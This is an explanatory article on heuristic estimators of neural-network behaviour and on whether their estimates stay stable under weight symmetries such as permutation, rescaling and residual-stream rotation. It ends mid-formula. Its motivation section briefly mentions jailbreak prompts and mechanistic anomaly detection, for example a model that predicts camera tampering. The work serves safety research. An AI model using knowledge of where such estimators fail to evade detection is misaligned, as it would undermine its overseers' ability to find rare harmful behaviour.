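# Should heuristic estimates of a neural network stay the same when its weights change but its function does not?

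## What is a heuristic estimator of a neural network?

A heuristic estimator of a neural network is an efficient procedure that predicts the network's average behaviour from its weights, the numbers set during training. In its pure form, the procedure never runs the network on examples. It starts from a compact description of the possible inputs, works out layer by layer how the network transforms that description, and treats two quantities as unrelated unless there is reason to think they are related. The result is a best guess that can be revised. The term comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

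We start with a network M whose weights are known and an exactly specified probability distribution over its inputs, such as independent normal random numbers or strings of tokens drawn independently from fixed lists. We want to know the average output, E[M(x)], or the probability that the output has some property, such as a language model ranking one particular unlikely token first. We usually can't compute either exactly unless the network is small. The standard approximation is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on randomly drawn inputs and averages the results. This works well for typical behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an event much rarer than one in n almost never turns up among n random inputs, so the estimate is almost always zero whether the true probability is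 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The average here is over inputs to one given network. Much of deep learning theory instead fixes the input and studies how the output varies over random choices of the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the two, since its algorithms are given the weights of a particular network.

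### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof verifier, a program that takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity and a set of heuristic arguments, and returns a number. Each heuristic argument identifies some structure in the problem that the estimator should account for, such as a correlation. The estimator returns a number even when it has no arguments, whereas a verifier leaves the statement's truth unsettled until it receives a valid proof.

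By default, a heuristic estimator uses the presumption of independence. If it has no information about how X and Y are related, it estimates the average of their product XY as E[X]E[Y].

Number theorists have long reasoned this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but their number can be estimated. A random integer up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, and so is the integer two above it. If the two events are independent, both happen with probability 1/ln²N, which gives an estimate of N/ln²N twin primes up to N. This estimate can be corrected. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Considering divisibility by 3, 5 and the larger primes lowers that chance. Christiano and colleagues say that all known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30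 per cent, and add that without a proof nobody can rule out a further consideration that changes it completely.

The same default also gives N/ln²N for prime pairs x and x + 1, which is badly wrong. One of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. An estimate of this kind is therefore uncertain in two ways. The primes may fall a little unevenly by chance, which the estimator can quantify. There may also be a correlation that nobody has pointed out, which the estimator's probabilities don't account for.

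*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example of how arguments revise an estimate. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the first digit, a 5, moves the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. The first argument was valid but moved the estimate away from the true sum. This is normal, and according to the 2022 paper even an ideal estimator should not be expected to improve with every argument. The estimator incorporates the arguments it receives but does not search for them, so the quality of its estimate depends on them.

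A general estimator of this sort remains hypothetical. "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) lists properties it should have, including linearity (the estimate of X + Y is the sum of the two estimates) and respect for proofs (the estimate obeys any bound that a supplied argument proves). The paper does not identify an estimator with all of them. For neural networks, there are only a few specific algorithms based on the presumption of independence.

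### Passing means and variances through the layers

The simplest kind of network alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies the incoming vector of activations by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, then replaces every negative entry with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The algorithms update a summary of the distribution of activations at each operation.

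If the activations entering a linear layer have mean vector m and covariance matrix C, the outgoing activations have mean exactly Wm + b and covariance exactly WCWᵀ. Variance-only propagation reduces computation by keeping only a mean and a variance for each unit. It gives outgoing unit i a variance equal to the sum over j of Wᵢⱼ²vⱼ, where vⱼ is the variance of incoming unit j. The full expression also contains a term for every pair of incoming units, proportional to their covariance. Variance-only propagation sets these terms to zero, using the presumption that the incoming units are independent.

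The ReLU needs more than a mean and a variance, because its average output depends on the whole shape of the distribution of z. The algorithms assume a Gaussian, the bell curve with the given mean μ and standard deviation σ. Christiano and colleagues justify the choice, in the version with covariances, on the ground that the Gaussian has the highest entropy for given means and covariances, which is to say that it assumes the least beyond them. Now write z = μ + σy, where y is a standard normal variable with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. The ReLU returns zero unless y is greater than −μ/σ, so its average is the integral of (μ + σy)φ(y) from −μ/σ upwards. The part with μ contributes μ times the probability that y exceeds −μ/σ, and that probability is Φ(μ/σ). For the other part, the antiderivative of yφ(y) is −φ(y), which leaves σφ(μ/σ). Hence

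E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

The same method gives the average square,

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance to hand to the next layer. The formula behaves sensibly at the extremes. When μ is many standard deviations above zero the ReLU hardly ever cuts anything off, and the mean stays near μ; far below zero the mean goes to zero. For μ = 0 and σ = 1 the mean is 0.399 and the variance 0.341. The estimator repeats the two steps until it reaches the output.

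These rules are older than the term "heuristic estimator". Wu and colleagues trace the formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU to Frey and Hinton (1999), and the propagation of a separate variance for every unit to Gast and Roth (2018). The term "mean propagation" refers to different algorithms in different papers. In the 2022 paper, the algorithm tracks only means, so it estimates the average of z² as 0 for a standard normal z, when the correct value is 1. The version in Wu and colleagues' paper also tracks one average variance per layer.

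The following example does not come from a paper, but a reader can check it by hand. Let the input x be a single standard normal number. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a final unit subtracts the second from the first and applies another ReLU. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the network computes ReLU(x), and its true average output is 0.399. Variance-only propagation correctly gives each hidden unit a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. It then gives the difference the correct mean of 0 but a variance of 0.682 instead of 1, because it treats the hidden units as uncorrelated when in fact they are never active together. Its final estimate is therefore 0.329, about 17 per cent too low.

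Covariance propagation fixes this by tracking the full covariance matrix and treating the activations as jointly Gaussian. In the example, the exact Gaussian formula gives the two hidden units a covariance of −0.159, which raises the variance of their difference to 1 and makes the estimate correct. The Gaussian assumption can still cause errors. Suppose the final unit adds the hidden units instead of subtracting them, so that the network computes |x|, whose true average is 0.798. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts about 9 per cent of its probability below zero, although |x| is never negative, and the estimate is 0.824. Cumulant propagation addresses such errors by tracking cumulants up to a chosen order. Cumulants are a sequence of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. From the third order on, they are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution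 departs from one. The computation required grows steeply with the order, since a layer of n units has n² entries in its covariance matrix and n³ in its table of third-order cumulants. Even so, Wu and colleagues found the method efficient enough to beat sampling for wide networks with random weights.

In a sparse version of covariance propagation that Christiano and colleagues describe, a heuristic argument is a list of pairs of positions in the computation. The estimator tracks the covariance of each listed pair and treats all other covariances as zero. For the network that computes ReLU(x), if the estimator already tracks the variances, adding the one pair of hidden units to the list would move the estimate from 0.329 to 0.399.

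### Why alignment researchers want such estimates

Developers mostly learn what a network does by running it on examples. A harmful output that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in any test. It can become common when the inputs change, especially when someone changes them on purpose, as with the "jailbreak" prompts that get language models past their safeguards. An estimate from the weights might reveal the risk before anyone has seen the failure, and training could then lower the estimate.

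The second use is detecting good behaviour that arises for an unusual reason, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a set of arguments explains why a network makes few errors on ordinary inputs. If the network also does well on a new input, but an estimator that has only those arguments predicts a large error, then the network must have succeeded for some other reason, and the input deserves a closer look. The 2022 paper gives the example of a model that predicts a smiling face on camera, either because it predicts a smiling person in the room or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

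Neither use is close to practice for large models. Wu and Hilton tried a partial version of the first on transformers, the architecture of current language models, with one, two and four layers. Their method still has to run the model on n random inputs. It records the model's last internal vector for each input and splits it into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated. Combining every first part with every remainder turns the n real vectors into n² synthetic ones, and the method counts how often these would produce the rare token. With 65,536 runs, there are more than four billion synthetic vectors, enough in principle to estimate the probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ on which they tested it. The method beat plain sampling but generally lost to importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the rare token. Importance sampling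 is likely to fail when such inputs are hard to find, which is the case Wu and Hilton care about most.

Recombining the parts assumes they are independent, but the splitting only makes them uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that a lack of correlation does not imply independence unless the activations are jointly Gaussian or meet a similarly strong condition, so the estimate can be biased. For example, a standard normal x and its absolute value have zero correlation, although x completely determines |x|.

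### The function and the weights

A network's average output depends only on what the network returns for each input and how likely each input is. So if two settings of the weights give the same output on every input, they have the same average output and the same probability of any rare output.

The estimator, however, works from the weights. It assumes that the particular hidden units they define are independent, and it fits its Gaussians to those units.

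In the small network above, changing a weight can change the estimate without changing the function. The final unit multiplies ReLU(−x) by −1. If that weight is changed to 0, the network still computes ReLU(x) on every input, because ReLU(−x) is positive only where x is negative, and the final unit already returned zero there. The true average is still 0.399, but the estimate from variance-only propagation jumps from 0.329 to 0.485. Covariance propagation, which was exactly right before the change, now also gives 0.485. One may take such a jump as a sign that the estimator is unsound, or as the ordinary behaviour of a best guess that starts from different information.

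## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same?

The change from −1 to 0 in the small network preserved its function only because of the values of the other weights. If the final unit had a positive bias, the same change would have altered the output. For other changes, the architecture alone guarantees that the function stays the same, whatever values the weights have.

### Symmetries, orbits and equivariance

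Write θ for all the weights and biases of a network and f_θ for the function it computes. A symmetry is an invertible transformation g of the weights for which

f_{g·θ}(x) = f_θ(x) for every input x and every θ.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, use essentially this definition and list several looser ones. Applying two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, and so does undoing one, so the symmetries form a mathematical group. The orbit of θ under a group of symmetries is the set of weight settings that those symmetries can turn θ into, so all networks in one orbit compute the same function.

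An estimator is invariant under a group if it returns the same number everywhere on an orbit. Its intermediate results usually can't be invariant. For example, reordering the hidden units also reorders the list of their means. Such a list is equivariant, which means it transforms along with the weights in a known way.

Equivariant steps add up to an invariant estimate. Suppose a symmetry replaces a layer's vector of activations h by Ah, for some invertible matrix A, and replaces the next layer's weights W by WA⁻¹ to compensate. If the estimator's mean m and covariance C for this layer are equivariant, they become Am and ACAᵀ. The next layer then receives the mean

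WA⁻¹ · Am = Wm

and the covariance

WA⁻¹ · ACAᵀ · (WA⁻¹)ᵀ = WCWᵀ,

exactly as before the change. A symmetry may transform several layers at once. In that case every step turns a transformed summary into the next transformed summary, and at the output there is nothing left to transform, because a symmetry leaves the output alone. The estimate is therefore the same as before.

The linear layers meet this condition for every invertible A, as long as the estimator keeps the full covariance matrix. The nonlinear layers must meet it too, so if the estimator turns (m, C) into (m⁺, C⁺) at a ReLU, it must turn (Am, ACAᵀ) into (Am⁺, AC⁺Aᵀ). Equivariance at every step is sufficient but not necessary for invariance. Neither property makes an estimate accurate, and even an estimator that returns 90 for every network is invariant.

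### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with

W₁ = [1 2; 3 −1], b₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = [2 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 1) the hidden units receive 4 and 2, and the output is 2·4 + 5·2 = 18. Now swap the two units, taking their weights along:

W₁ = [3 −1; 1 2], b₁ = (0, 1), W₂ = [5 2].

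The hidden units now receive 2 and 4, and the output is 5·2 + 2·4 = 18 again. To see that this works for every input, write the swap as a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, so ReLU(Pz) = P ReLU(z). Since PᵀP is the identity matrix,

W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁).

This works for any activation function that treats all units alike. Rescaling depends on a special property of the ReLU, namely that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for every positive c. In the example, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 gives (10, 20) and 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives 0.2. The input to its ReLU is now 40 instead of 4, but the unit still contributes 0.2·40 = 8 to the output. A negative c would change the function, because the unit would turn on where it used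 to be off.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule behind both cases. If an activation function σ satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for two invertible matrices A and B, then replacing W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. The activation therefore determines the symmetries. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, allows sign flips, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but not rescaling.

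In a deep network, the rescalings of neighbouring layers combine. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, assign a positive factor λ to every unit, with λ = 1 for inputs and outputs. They multiply the weight from unit j to unit i by λᵢ/λⱼ, and the bias of unit i by λᵢ. The factor for each hidden unit can take any positive value. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, count about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ orderings of the units in a single layer of 128.

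Rotating the hidden units of a ReLU network, on the other hand, changes its function. The earlier network for |x|, which adds the two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), shows this clearly. Rotate the pair of units by 45 degrees with

R = (1/√2)[1 −1; 1 1],

and rotate back afterwards by replacing the outgoing weights [1 1] with [1 1]Rᵀ = [0 √2]. Without the ReLUs this would cancel perfectly. With them, the first unit now receives √2x and the second receives 0 for every input. The output has weight 0 on the first unit and weight √2 on the second, so the network returns zero everywhere instead of |x|. The ReLU cuts off negative values along each coordinate axis, and the rotation has moved the activations relative to those axes.

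### Rotating the residual stream

Residual connections add a block's input to its output. Deng and colleagues note that reordering or rescaling the channels of one therefore requires doing the same to the other, or the sum will combine mismatched channels. In a transformer, a single vector called the residual stream runs through the whole model, so any change to its coordinates requires a matching change to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

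The compensation is that the stream allows many more changes. Write h for the stream, a vector of d numbers, and simplify a transformer block to

h_new = h + W_out σ(W_in N(h)),

where N is a normalisation that keeps the size of the vector under control. The activation σ acts on W_in N(h), which is inside the block, and never on the stream itself. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ = I. Replace every W_in by W_in Qᵀ and every W_out by QW_out. The matrix that writes the input tokens into the stream also gets a factor Q on the left, and the matrix that reads the final prediction gets a factor Qᵀ on the right. If the stream now holds Qh in place of h, and if N(Qh) = QN(h), the block computes

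Qh + QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQ N(h)) = Q(h + W_out σ(W_in N(h))).

The rotation carries over from block to block, and the final matrix undoes it. The units inside each block receive the same numbers as before. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language models to store them with four-bit numbers, credits this result to Ashkboos and colleagues, who proved it in 2024.

Everything depends on the normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides h by its root-mean-square size:

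N(h) = h / √(|h|²/d + ε),

with a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. A rotation doesn't change the length |h|, so the denominator stays the same and N(Qh) = QN(h), as required.

In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a trained gain, which breaks the symmetry. Suppose h = (3, 4), the gains are 1 and 2, and a quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a). We can ignore the division, which is the same in both orders. Applying the gains and then turning gives (3, 8) and then (−8, 3), while turning first gives (−4, 3) and then (−4, 6). We can restore the symmetry by folding the gains into the weights that follow. If γ is the vector of gains, then W_in(diag(γ)N(h)) = (W_in diag(γ))N(h), so we can replace W_in by W_in diag(γ) and set all the gains to 1. This also preserves the function, and afterwards every rotation is a symmetry.

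Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains are not folded, the only changes of coordinates that preserve the function are reorderings combined with sign flips, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains in every layer. He found no such pair in the five public models he checked. A researcher who wants to keep the file format as it is therefore has 2^d · d! changes of coordinates to choose from, instead of the continuous family that folding the gains allows.

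The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the part of h along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation generally moves h relative to that direction. For h = (3, 4), subtracting first gives (−0.5, 0.5), which the quarter turn sends to (−0.5, −0.5). Turning first gives (−4, 3), and subtracting then gives (−3.5, 3.5), which points in a different direction. According to Sweeney, LayerNorm permits only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once in the weights as stored.

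Moving a linear operation fixes this too. Subtracting the average means multiplying by the matrix I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes how to absorb this matrix into the weights that write to the stream, and the gains and offsets into the weights that read from it. Every contribution to the stream then has an average of zero, so subtracting the average has no effect and LayerNorm acts as RMSNorm. The rewritten model has the full rotational symmetry.

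These equalities hold in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer introduces small differences. When Sweeney applied random permitted reorderings and sign flips to seven models, their output scores moved by at most 0.000128. As a control, he flipped signs independently in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm doesn't permit this, and the discrepancy was 105.8. So once the gains are folded in, no direction in the residual stream is special as far as the function is concerned. Training may still favour some directions, because common optimisers treat each coordinate separately.

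### Inside the attention heads

A transformer also contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query W_Q h at one position and a key W_K h′ at another, and the inner product of the two determines how much the first position takes from the second. Doubling all queries and halving all keys leaves every inner product unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix A we can replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K, since

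(AW_Q h)ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀW_K h′ = hᵀW_QᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀW_K h′ = (W_Q h)ᵀ(W_K h′).

A head's output passes through two further matrices, W_V and then W_O, with only a weighted sum over positions between them. Replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ therefore leaves the function unchanged for any invertible B. Reordering whole heads also leaves it unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier theorem that these are all the symmetries of an attention layer taken on its own, apart from exceptional cases such as matrices of reduced rank.

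How the model encodes word order also affects the symmetries. The original transformer adds a fixed vector for each position to the input. This only shifts what the head receives, and Tran and colleagues confirm that every symmetry survives. Most recent models instead use rotary encodings, which divide the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the position. The inner product becomes (W_Q h)ᵀR(W_K h′), where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions. A now cancels only if it commutes with R for every distance. In each pair of coordinates, only a rotation combined with a scaling does so, which leaves two free numbers per pair. A head with 128 coordinates therefore goes from 128² = 16,384 free numbers to 128. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that the group is larger if several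 pairs rotate at the same speed. W_V and W_O keep their full freedom because the rotation never comes between them.

Some models save memory by letting several heads share one set of keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) explains that the heads in each group must then share one transformation of their queries, instead of each having its own.

### Compact and non-compact groups

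A group of matrices is compact if its entries stay within fixed bounds and it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Permutations form a finite set, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1 in size. Neither changes the sum of the squared weights in the matrices they act on. Rescalings are unbounded, because one can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by an arbitrarily large number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. An orbit under rescaling is therefore also unbounded, and there is no uniform distribution over it with which to take an average.

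| Change to the weights | Free continuous numbers | Compact? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering n hidden units | none, but n! orderings | yes |
| Rescaling n ReLU units | n | no |
| Rotating a residual stream of width d | d(d − 1)/2 | yes |
| Queries and keys of a head of size k | k² | no |
| The same with rotary encodings | k | no |
| Values and outputs of a head of size k | k² | no |

For a residual stream of width 4,096, the rotations alone have about 8.4 million free parameters. The group of query and key transformations is non-compact even with rotary encodings, because each pair of coordinates can still be scaled by any positive factor in the queries and by its inverse in the keys.

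### Are there other symmetries of ReLU networks?

For ordinary ReLU networks, the answer depends on whether the question is about rules that work for all weight settings or about single settings. Deng and colleagues answer it for rules that are quasianalytic maps from the whole space of weights to itself. A quasianalytic map is roughly a smooth map whose behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. They prove that any such map that preserves the function at every setting must be a reordering combined with positive rescalings. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose hidden layers have at least two channels.

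Single settings can have further equivalents. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, for instance, its incoming weights can be anything. There are also cases in which every unit is doing some work. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, three units whose inputs always add up to zero satisfy

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

At (1, −2), for example, both sides equal 2. No reordering or positive rescaling turns the left-hand network into the right-hand one, because every incoming weight vector has been reversed. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of an older theorem, networks with one hidden layer have extra symmetries only where two units switch on along the same boundary. This example has an extra symmetry even though its three units have different boundaries, so the summary leaves out a condition.

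Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a complete test for whether two weight settings of a ReLU network with one hidden layer are equivalent under their extended list of symmetries. They split each ReLU into a crease and a linear part, ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, where the crease |z|/2 is the same for z and −z. Two weight settings are equivalent exactly when they have the same total crease strength along each boundary and the same remaining linear function plus constant. Creases along different boundaries can't cancel each other, so this test also decides whether the two networks compute the same function.

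The three-unit coincidence disappears if any one of the weights moves slightly. In deeper networks, extra freedom can be more robust. The small network from the start of this section computes ReLU(x) for every value of the changed weight at or below zero. If the final unit has a slightly negative bias, this freedom survives any sufficiently small change to the other weights. The unit that computes ReLU(−x) could be deleted without changing the function, but this kind of freedom doesn't require a removable unit. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct an open set of weight settings, with positive volume, in which no unit can be removed and each setting still has a continuous family of further equivalents.

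Their main theorem shows that whenever the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there is also an open set of settings whose only equivalents are reorderings and rescalings. Neither result establishes how common the two situations are. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated this for randomly initialised networks by counting the independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function. The probability of having no hidden symmetries, meaning none beyond reordering and rescaling, fell towards 0 as depth increased and rose towards 1 as width and input dimension increased. Training might change these probabilities. In any case, an estimator that is invariant under reordering and rescaling could still return different numbers for two networks that compute the same function.

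### Symmetries of the average

The quantity an estimator is meant to predict can stay the same even when the function changes. Suppose the input x is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and we replace the first layer's weights W₁ with W₁Q for some orthogonal Q. The network now computes f(Qx) instead of f(x), which is generally a different output for the same input. But Qx has the same distribution as x, so the average output and the probability of every rare output are unchanged. In one dimension, for example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have the same average. This symmetry depends on the input distribution as well as the network, and it would disappear if the inputs had unequal variances and Q mixed them.

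A training loss can have symmetries that the function lacks. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* gives the example of a loss that depends only on inner products between outputs. Rotating all the outputs together leaves this loss unchanged but rotates the average output vector.

Zhao and colleagues use the term "distribution symmetry" for a transformation that preserves an expectation over the inputs without necessarily preserving each output. Such a transformation can preserve the average output but change the distribution of outputs. For example, if a network multiplies a standard normal input by a weight w, its average output is zero for every w. But changing w from 1 to 100 raises the probability that the output exceeds 5 from less than one in a million to almost one half.

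## How far do existing estimates change under these transformations?

Some estimates stay the same after every reordering, rescaling and rotation, while others change by a factor of a hundred or more. The difference comes from what information the estimator carries from one layer to the next. Variance-only propagation carries the least, and a small example shows what it loses.

### A residual stream with two coordinates

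Let the residual stream be h = (2g, 0), where g is a standard normal variable, and let a neuron have weights (1, 0), so its input is z = 2g. The true variance of z is 4. Variance-only propagation correctly gives 1²·4 + 0²·0 = 4, since the coordinates have variances 4 and 0.

Rotating the stream by an angle θ turns it into (2g cos θ, 2g sin θ) and the neuron's weights into (cos θ, sin θ). The neuron still receives

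2g cos²θ + 2g sin²θ = 2g.

But the coordinates now have variances 4cos²θ and 4sin²θ, and variance-only propagation combines them into

cos²θ · 4cos²θ + sin²θ · 4sin²θ = 3 + cos 4θ.

The missing 1 − cos 4θ comes from the covariance between the two coordinates, which are both multiples of g. The estimate is correct when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and falls to 2 at 45 degrees.

At 45 degrees, the estimate of E[ReLU(z)] falls from 0.80 to 0.56. The estimated probability that z exceeds 6 falls much further, from 0.00135 to about 0.000011, because 6 is now 4.24 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3. The rotation can also make an estimate too high. A neuron that reads the second coordinate always receives 0, but after the rotation, variance-only propagation gives it a variance of 2 as well.

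Wider streams allow larger errors. Suppose that only one of d coordinates varies, with variance 4, and that a rotation spreads it evenly over all of them. Each coordinate then has variance 4/d and each of the neuron's weights is 1/√d, so the estimate is d · (1/d) · (4/d) = 4/d instead of 4. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives almost the same example without mentioning rotations. In it, a network copies a standard normal input to m hidden units and averages the copies, so the output has variance 1. Treating the units as independent gives 1/m. The paper also lists six papers from 2015 to 2025 that assume independent coordinates in this way.

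*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that a few coordinates in the streams of real transformers have a scale orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and confirms this for models with one to four layers. Suppose a stream of width 512 has one coordinate with standard deviation 100 and 511 independent ones with standard deviation 1. A neuron that reads one of the ordinary coordinates has variance 1, and variance-only propagation gives the correct value. A random rotation spreads the total variance of 10,511 over the whole stream, and the estimate for the same neuron typically rises to about 20. The estimated probability that the neuron's input exceeds 6 then rises from one in a billion to about 9 per cent.

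The other symmetries leave the estimate unchanged. Reordering hidden units only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by λ multiplies its variance by λ², which cancels the factor of 1/λ² from the squared outgoing weight. Flipping the sign of a stream coordinate doesn't change the squares. With unfolded gains, the RMSNorm models that Sweeney checked allow no other changes to the stream's coordinates, so the estimate is stable for the files as stored and changes only after someone folds the gains into the weights and rotates the stream.

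### Keeping the covariances

At 45 degrees the rotated stream has the covariance matrix [2 2; 2 2], and the neuron's two weights are both 1/√2, so covariance propagation gives z a variance of ½(2 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 4. It gives 4 at every other angle too, because it keeps the off-diagonal covariances that variance-only propagation drops.

The general reason for the difference is that the methods approximate activations with different classes of distributions. Covariance propagation belongs to a family of methods that Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes as tracking how a network processes its activations. At each layer, the algorithm works out what the layer does to the current distribution, then replaces the result with a member of some simple class. Every invertible linear map takes Gaussians to Gaussians, so the class of all Gaussians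 is the same in every basis. If a Gaussian has independent coordinates, reordering or rescaling them keeps them independent, but a rotation usually makes them dependent.

Christiano and colleagues' sparse version of covariance propagation lies in between because it tracks only the pairs of positions that a heuristic argument lists. In the original basis of the two-coordinate example, the list can be empty. After the rotation, the list must include the one pair of stream coordinates for the estimate to return to 4. If a rotation spreads one varying coordinate over 512, the exact answer requires all 130,816 pairs. The basis therefore affects both the estimate when the list is empty and the number of pairs needed for an exact answer.

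The covariance matrix must also pass through the ReLUs. There are exact formulas for this, and there is a series. Kuang and Lin derive exact closed forms for ReLU and several other activation functions. Wright, Nakahira and Moura derived a series in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), and Wu and colleagues restate it with Hermite polynomials. These are the polynomials He₁(y) = y, He₂(y) = y² − 1 and so on, any two of which are uncorrelated when y is a standard normal number. For a unit whose input Y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, define the coefficient

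aₖ = E[ReLU(Y) Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)] / σᵏ.

The covariance of units i and j after the ReLU is then the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of

aₖ(i) · aₖ(j) · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ / k!,

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are their inputs. In the earlier network with hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the inputs have covariance −1. The first term of the series is −0.25, the second brings the sum to −0.170, and the fourth (the third is zero) to −0.164. The exact value is −0.159. An estimator that stops after the first term gives the network an average output of 0.434 instead of 0.399.

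Stopping early preserves the rescaling symmetry. If we multiply unit i's incoming weights and bias by λᵢ, then μ and σ are also multiplied by λᵢ, and (Y − μ)/σ stays the same. ReLU(Y) is multiplied by λᵢ and σᵏ by λᵢᵏ, so aₖ(i) changes by the factor λᵢ¹⁻ᵏ. The k-th power of the covariance changes by λᵢᵏλⱼᵏ. Every term of the series therefore changes by λᵢλⱼ, the same factor as the true covariance, and the next layer's weights cancel it. The truncated estimate in the example is 0.434 at every scale.

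Residual connections need one more quantity, because a block's output is correlated with the stream to which the block adds it. For a standard normal x, the sum x + ReLU(x) has variance 2.34, of which 1 comes from the covariance between the two parts. Variance-only propagation leaves this out and gives 1.34, even in the best basis. Kuang and Lin work out the covariance exactly. Write K for the covariance matrix of a block's hidden units and L for the matrix of their covariances with the stream. The new covariance matrix of the stream is

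C + W_out K W_outᵀ + W_out L + LᵀW_outᵀ.

Rotating the stream by Q leaves K unchanged and turns L into LQᵀ and W_out into QW_out. This multiplies the whole expression by Q on the left and Qᵀ on the right, which is the equivariance an invariant estimate needs. A transformer also has RMSNorm layers, which need their own rule. Dividing by the square root of the estimated average of |h|²/d would keep the invariance, because that average depends only on |m|² and the trace of C (the sum of its diagonal entries), neither of which changes under rotation.

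Covariance propagation can still be inaccurate. Kuang and Lin construct a network whose hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability and whose output is α if this value exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise, so the output is always 0. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the hidden value exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, which makes the estimate 0.023α. The error grows without limit as α does, and no change of basis would reduce it.

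### Cumulant propagation in wide random networks

Wu and colleagues' algorithm extends covariance propagation to higher cumulants. It first picks a maximum order K. The input is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose other cumulants are all zero. At a linear layer with weights W, the algorithm multiplies each table of cumulants by one copy of W per index. The third-order cumulants, for example, become

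κ_abc = Σ W_ai W_bj W_cl κ_ijl,

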